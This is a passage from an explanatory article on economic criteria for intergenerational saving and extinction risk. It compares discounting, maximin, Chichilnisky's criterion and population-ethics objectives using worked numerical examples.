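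In *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls' Just Savings Principle*, Figuieres, Long and Tidball (2016) found the same pattern in a model with different production and welfare functions. A higher weight on the minimum makes the poorest generations better off and prolongs the initial period of equality. They argue that the criterion captures part of Rawls's view of saving because it lets a poor society develop without requiring so much of its first generations.

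The criterion also protects distant generations if the planner discounts heavily. With a discount factor of 0.5, consumption under the discounted plan starts at 50 and shrinks towards zero. If the lowest level has a weight of at least one third, the best plan instead gives every generation 33.3.

The main objection is that later generations may abandon the plan. With equal weights and a discount factor of 0.9, the first generation consumes 26.8 and leaves a stock of 109.8. The plan requires the second generation to consume 26.8 too, but if it applies the same criterion to itself and its descendants, it faces the original problem with a larger stock and consumes 29.4. If every generation does this, consumption grows by about 10% per generation, and its growth never reaches the planned 35%. The tenth generation then consumes 62 instead of 74. Ha-Huy and Nguyen acknowledge this inconsistency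 and suggest looking for saving rules that each generation would be willing to follow, given that later ones will follow them too.

### Discounting by rank instead of date

In the mixed criterion, two equally poor generations can still count differently because one lives earlier. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, remove this difference by discounting according to rank. They arrange the generations from worst off to best off, whatever their dates, and calculate

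(1 − δ)(u₍₁₎ + δu₍₂₎ + δ²u₍₃₎ + …),

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest welfare level, u₍₂₎ the second lowest, and so on. For example, (5, 10, 10, 10, …) and (10, 5, 10, 10, …) get the same score, while an ordinary discounted total is higher for the second. The discount factor now expresses aversion to inequality, not a preference for the present.

When each generation is better off than the one before, the order by rank is also the order by date, so the score equals an ordinary discounted total. In the stock example, a factor of 0.9 therefore gives the same plan as discounting by date, and the first generation still consumes only 10. The criteria differ when discounting by date would make later generations poorer. With a factor of 0.5, the rank-based criterion keeps consumption constant at 33.3, because any generation that fell below the others would receive the greatest weight. The same holds for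 every factor up to 2/3. Lowering the factor, which expresses a stronger aversion to inequality, thus reduces growth until the plan coincides with maximin.

If future generations will be richer despite climate change, a planner who is more averse to inequality discounts their gains more heavily. Zuber and Asheim say such a planner would side with William Nordhaus, who recommended gradual cuts in emissions, over Nicholas Stern, who called for immediate action. If climate change will make future generations poorer, the discount rate should be negative, which supports strong action now.

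The method has trouble with streams such as (1, 0, 0, 0, …), because arranging them from worst to best would put the 1 after infinitely many 0s, where it has no finite rank. Zuber and Asheim extend their criterion to such cases by ignoring welfare above the level that infinitely many later generations stay close to or fall below. As a result, (100, 1, 1, 1, …) ties with (1, 1, 1, 1, …). The main objection to the criterion is that it gives a society expecting endless poverty no reason to prefer a prosperous present to a poor one.

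On streams that we can arrange in rising order, the criterion satisfies both strong Pareto and anonymity and still gives each stream a score. This does not contradict Basu and Mitra's theorem, because the streams in their proof contain infinitely many 0s as well as 1s, so no rearrangement puts all the 0s before the 1s. Asheim and Zuber show in *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams* that as the discount factor approaches zero, the extended criterion approaches a version of leximin that ranks every pair of streams. That version also ignores generations without a finite rank.

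### Giving weight to the distant future

Graciela Chichilnisky's criterion keeps the discounted total and adds a term for welfare in the very long run. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, requires that neither the present nor the future be a dictator. A discounted total makes the present a dictator because, if welfare is bounded and one stream has a higher discounted total than another, there is always a date after which no change to either stream could reverse the ranking. A long-run average makes the future a dictator because changes to any finite number of generations cannot affect it.

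Combining the two kinds of score avoids both problems. In a simple form, Chichilnisky's criterion is

(1 − θ)(λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + …) + θ × (the limit of uₜ as t grows),

where the weights λ are positive and have a finite total. If welfare never settles down to a limit, we can use the limit inferior, which is the limit of the infimum over all generations from t onwards. A gain to any single generation always raises the first term. The second term gives the far future a share of the total weight that does not shrink with distance.

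This criterion often fails to select a saving plan. Suppose that in the earlier economy with diminishing returns, where an amount x left behind becomes 20√x, the stock starts at 100, welfare is logarithmic, and the discount factor is 0.5. The best discounted plan gives every generation 75. But the second term is highest if consumption eventually approaches 100, which requires a few generations to consume less than 75 while the stock grows. For example, the first generation could consume 50 and the second 71, after which consumption would pass 75 and keep rising.

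If the first generation begins this sacrifice, the discounted total falls by about 0.35. If the second generation begins it, the loss is half as large, and after ten generations of delay it is about a thousandth as large. The long-run benefit is the same in every case, so it is always better to wait one more generation. But if every generation waits, consumption stays at 75 for ever and the benefit never comes, so no plan is best. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long regard this as the criterion's major problem, and it was one of their reasons for proposing the mixed criterion.

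A discount rate that falls towards zero over time can restore a best plan, and Chichilnisky's results for a renewable resource involve such a rate. Suppose the weights on successive generations are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The weight on each distant generation is then almost equal to the weight on the next, so the discounted part also favours long-run consumption of 100 and no longer conflicts with the other term. But the plan works only if later generations keep to the original weights. If each generation restarts the series with a weight of 1 on itself, it consumes most of what it inherits and expects its descendants to save. Consumption then settles at about 48, although every generation plans for it to rise towards 100.

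## The chance that later generations never exist

Criteria for endless streams treat every later generation as certain to exist. But a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid could end human history, so a planner also has to decide how much weight to give people who may never live.

### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Suppose each generation has the same probability p of being the last, whatever the planner does. The first generation certainly exists, the second exists with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. If generation t would have a welfare of uₜ, expected total welfare is

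u₁ + (1 − p)u₂ + (1 − p)²u₃ + …

This is a discounted sum with a factor of 1 − p. If welfare is 1 in every generation, the sum equals 1/p, which is also the expected number of generations. A risk of 2% gives an expected 50 generations.

The planner discounts later welfare here only because it may never occur. At a risk of 2%, the tenth generation has a weight of 0.83. If the planner learned that this generation would certainly exist, its weight would rise to 1. A planner who discounts welfare merely because it comes later would have no reason to change the weight.

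Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre (2010), in *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain*, consider extinction risk the most solid justification for discounting in a utilitarian sum. They reject the common argument that planners may discount because individuals do, since a person's neglect of their own old age does not entitle a planner to neglect other people.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that purely selfish people have reason to discount for both their own death and human extinction, since either would end their consumption. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare in a population of constant size has reason to discount only for extinction, because births replace the people who die. If the annual extinction risk is p and the population grows at a rate n, each year has (1 − p)(1 + n) times the weight of the one before. With growth of 1% a year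 and an extinction risk of 0.1%, the weight rises by about 0.9% a year, and expected total welfare is infinite.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting*, justify the discounted sum with an argument similar to Harsanyi's veil of ignorance. They assign people equal probabilities in the original position, conditional on each person's generation surviving. The argument works only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, which rules out the case of 1% growth.

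### The rate in the Stern Review

The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, rejected on ethical grounds the practice of discounting the future only because it comes later. It still used a discount rate of 0.1% a year to allow for the chance of extinction. That rate implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the next century and an expected future of 1,000 years. The 98% saving figure in Dasgupta's table is based on the same rate.

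Llavador and colleagues find that rate reasonable, and note that William Nordhaus used a yearly discount factor of 0.985 in 2008. If the risk of extinction were the only reason for that factor, humanity would have a 78% chance of dying out within a century. Most of Nordhaus's discounting therefore needs another justification.

A fixed rate also assumes that we know the risk. At exactly 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If the yearly risk is instead equally likely to be 0.19% or 0.01%, the average is the same, but the chance of surviving that long is about 18%, and the expected future is about 5,300 years. The longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the risk was low all along, so the appropriate discount rate falls over time.

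### Who counts as the worst-off

Before applying maximin to an uncertain future, a planner must decide how to treat generations that may never exist. If people who never exist count as having zero welfare, every policy that gives positive welfare to everyone who lives has a minimum of zero, because a constant risk of extinction makes extinction certain eventually. Maximin then ranks all these policies equally, so the planner has to consider only the worst-off among people who come to exist. Which generations exist still depends on chance, and the planner can account for this in several ways.

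For example, suppose the first generation certainly exists and the second has a one-half chance of existing. The planner can choose among three plans:

| Welfare of the two generations | Lowest possible level | Expected lowest level | Lowest expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (6, 3) | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| (3, 5) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

A planner who looks at the lowest level anyone might have chooses (4, 4), whatever the probabilities. The expected lowest level is an average over the two possible histories. Under (6, 3), the lowest level is 6 if the first generation is alone and 3 if the second also exists, so the average is 4.5. The last column shows the lower of the two generations' expected welfare, counting non-existence as zero. Maximising this figure selects (3, 5), which gives the second generation more because it is less likely to exist, and that seems a strange reason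 to favour anyone.

A planner who maximises the expected sum also chooses (6, 3), which has an expected sum of 7.5, compared with 6 for (4, 4) and 5.5 for (3, 5).

### When a maximin planner can ignore extinction

Llavador and colleagues study a planner who maximises the expected lowest level among those who ever live:

p[u₁ + (1 − p)min(u₁, u₂) + (1 − p)²min(u₁, u₂, u₃) + …].

The first case is a resource that never grows. A planner who maximises the expected minimum divides it among the generations in exactly the same way as one who maximises the expected sum. Both leave less for later generations because those generations are less likely to exist. The last generation in any history is therefore the worst off, so the expected minimum is p times the expected sum.

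With a stock of 100, a risk of 2% and logarithmic welfare, both planners give the first generation 2, the second 1.96 and the fiftieth about 0.74. If welfare is instead the logarithm of 1 plus consumption, an extra unit has only limited value even to someone with nothing, so both planners use up the stock in 75 generations, although a 76th has a 22% chance of existing. Averaging over chances can therefore remove the protection people usually expect from maximin.

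The result changes when the economy is productive. In Llavador and colleagues' second model, each generation divides its skilled labour among producing goods, teaching the next generation and leisure, and its output between consumption and investment. Let ξ be the amount of skilled labour the next generation gets for each unit spent on teaching. If (1 − p)ξ is at least 1, the maximin planner chooses the same path as if extinction were impossible, and every generation has the highest level of welfare that can last forever. The proof covers economies that start with a particular ratio of capital to skill, and Llavador and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for other starting ratios.

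The earlier stock of 100 that grows by half each generation shows why productivity matters. Without extinction risk, maximin gives every generation 33.3. If the first generation takes one more unit, every later generation must consume half a unit less to keep consumption constant among them. The lowest level rises by 1 if the first generation turns out to be the last, and otherwise falls by 0.5. With a 2% risk, the expected change is

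0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.47,

so the first generation should not take the extra unit. Only a risk above one third per generation would make it worthwhile. If the stock grew more slowly, a smaller risk would be enough.

To judge which case is realistic, Llavador and colleagues suppose that about 5% of the labour force teaches and that skill and population stay constant. This gives a ξ of about 20, so their condition would fail only if the extinction risk were above 95% per generation. The estimate assumes that only teaching limits how fast skill can grow, but the condition would hold comfortably even if ξ were much lower.

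For the utilitarian planner, by contrast, the expected sum can be infinite if (1 − p)ξ is greater than 1, so Llavador and colleagues compare growth paths with a version of the overtaking criterion. This criterion always ranks the faster-growing path higher, as in the earlier stock example without discounting. As growth approaches the highest rate the economy allows, the first generation's welfare approaches zero. They find the equal path much more acceptable.

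The contrast is so extreme partly because doubling both consumption and leisure doubles welfare in their model, so a gain for the rich counts as much as an equal gain for the poor. In the stock example with logarithmic welfare and a 2% risk, the utilitarian planner has the first generation consume 2, and consumption then grows by 47% per generation. The first eight generations consume less than the 33.3 they would get under maximin, but all later ones consume more.

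### Paying to reduce the risk

In these models, the planner cannot affect the chance of extinction. Suppose instead that each generation has a welfare of 1 and faces a 2% risk of being the last, but can cut that risk to 1% by giving up 10% of its welfare. If every generation does so, the expected number of generations rises from 50 to 100. A utilitarian planner accepts the sacrifice because the expected sum of welfare rises from 50 to 100 × 0.9 = 90. A maximin planner rejects it because the minimum welfare among the generations that exist falls from 1 to 0.9.

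The utilitarian ranking depends on the horizon:

| Generations counted (T) | Expected sum without the sacrifice | Expected sum with the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| 24 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 57.1 |
| No end | 50 | 90 |

The utilitarian sum first ranks the sacrifice higher at T = 24, or after about 700 years if a generation lasts 30 years. Maximin ranks it lower at every horizon.

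As in earlier examples, discounting for time on top of extinction risk can prevent the crossing. Here a further discount rate of 8% per generation, only about 0.26% a year, is enough. If a planner describes all discounting as extinction risk, a small preference for the present can therefore hide a decision not to prevent extinction.

The first generation's sacrifice raises the expected sum whether or not later generations cooperate. If only the first generation reduces the risk, the expected sum is 0.9 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.4, which is above 50. If all later generations will reduce it, the first generation raises the sum from 89.2 to 90 by doing the same. A utilitarian in any generation therefore has a reason to make the sacrifice, whereas later generations abandon some of the saving plans described earlier.

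Growiec and Prettner argue that awareness of extinction risk can discourage prevention, because people who believe that humanity may soon die out become more impatient and so have less reason to make long-term investments. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people expect to reduce the risk.

That exception covers the most important case for a utilitarian planner. If every generation has welfare 1 and faces risk p, the future after the present generation is worth 1/p on average if it happens. Removing the present generation's risk raises the chance of that future by p, so the gain is p × 1/p = 1, or one generation's welfare, whether the risk is 2% or 20%. A higher risk does reduce the value of investments that leave the risk unchanged. For example, if the risk per generation rises from 2% to 10%, the weight on a sea wall's benefits ten generations from now falls from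 82% to 35%.

### Whether additional generations make the future better

The two objectives disagree about the sacrifice because only the sum gives value to additional lives. Of the 100 expected generations, 50 would have existed anyway, and they lose 0.1 each, or 5 units in total. The other 50 exist only because of the sacrifice and add 0.9 each, or 45 units, so the sum rises by 40. Maximin counts the loss of 0.1 but not the additional lives.

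The example leaves out the harm that extinction would do to people who are already alive. Suppose the catastrophe destroys all the welfare of the last generation. A maximin planner who looks at the lowest level in each history is then indifferent, because some generation will eventually be last under either policy. A planner who instead compares each existing generation's expected welfare gets 0.98 without the sacrifice and 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 with it, and so would reject the 10% sacrifice but accept one of up to about 1%.

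The best-known objection to valuing additional lives is the philosopher Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion. For any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living has a higher sum of welfare. Suppose a drastic policy reduces extinction risk to 0.01% per generation but leaves each generation with a welfare of 0.01, where only lives above zero are worth living. The expected number of generations is then 10,000, so the expected sum is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, twice what it would be without the policy.

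Some utilitarians accept this conclusion, arguing that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable and that we may be imagining lives that are actually bad. Others subtract a positive critical level from each person's welfare before summing. With a critical level of 0.1, the drastic policy scores −900 and doing nothing scores 45, so the planner rejects the policy. The planner still chooses the original 10% sacrifice at any critical level below 0.8. But a critical level also implies, awkwardly, that adding someone whose life is worth living can make the outcome worse.

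A planner can also use an objective in which value rises less than proportionally with population size. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* applies such objectives, known as number-dampened utilitarianism, in a climate model where policy affects the risk of early extinction. If value is average welfare multiplied by the square root of the number of generations, then doubling the number of generations raises value by about 41%, enough to justify a 10% loss of welfare. The drastic policy would fail this test, though an even larger population with equally poor lives could pass.

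In the study, low inequality aversion and a preference for large populations favoured the most ambitious climate policy, with some exceptions. Greater inequality aversion makes a sacrifice by the present generation count for less, but it also reduces the benefit of lowering the risk of extinction.

*Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier et al., 2023) uses a related model, in which planners with very low and very high inequality aversion both favour immediate action. The more averse planner gives less weight to ordinary climate damage but more to a catastrophe. The preference for large populations hardly matters at either extreme. Strong concern for the worst-off can therefore support reducing a catastrophic risk when the catastrophe counts as a very bad outcome. In the 10% example, a maximin planner has no such reason, because non-existence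 does not count as a welfare level.

The corresponding objection to maximin is that it can make a planner indifferent to whether there is a future at all. If every generation has a welfare of 1, maximin ranks a history of one generation as highly as one of a thousand. If the last of the thousand has 0.99, it ranks the shorter history higher. Llavador and colleagues, who report that three economists raised this objection to their criterion, reply that it is not critical while the planner cannot affect the risk of extinction, but concede that it becomes serious once the planner can.

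The expected minimum consumption can rise when extinction becomes more likely. Under the earlier plan for the fixed resource, consumption starts at 2 and falls by 2% per generation. If people follow the same plan but the extinction risk doubles from 2% to 4%, the expected minimum rises from 1.01 to 1.35, because fewer of the poorer generations are likely to exist.

One of the three economists, Klaus Nehring, suggested multiplying the minimum by the number of generations. Llavador and colleagues also consider giving each generation after the first a smaller weight β, so that a history of T generations scores

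(1 + (T − 1)β) × the lowest level.

In the 10% example, the sacrifice is worthwhile if β is more than about 0.0025, so placing even a very small value on additional generations reverses the maximin verdict. But if β is positive and the planner can extend history far enough, the repugnant conclusion returns.

A defender of maximin can instead deny that the indifference is a mistake. Someone who never exists is not worse off than anyone and cannot complain, whereas the people who make the sacrifice can. This reply is less convincing when the additional people would have terrible lives, which most of us think is a reason not to create them. The defender then has to explain why the fact that someone would have a bad life counts against creating them, but the fact that they would have a good life does not count in favour.

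Another reply is that maximin only governs how to divide benefits among people who exist, and that a separate principle requires us to keep society going. Rawls's just savings principle is an example, since it requires each generation to preserve just institutions for the next. A society that let itself die out to avoid a modest sacrifice would arguably violate that duty. But the duty does not determine how much a generation must give up to reduce the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, so this reply still needs a way to weigh the survival of later generations against the welfare of those who make the sacrifice.
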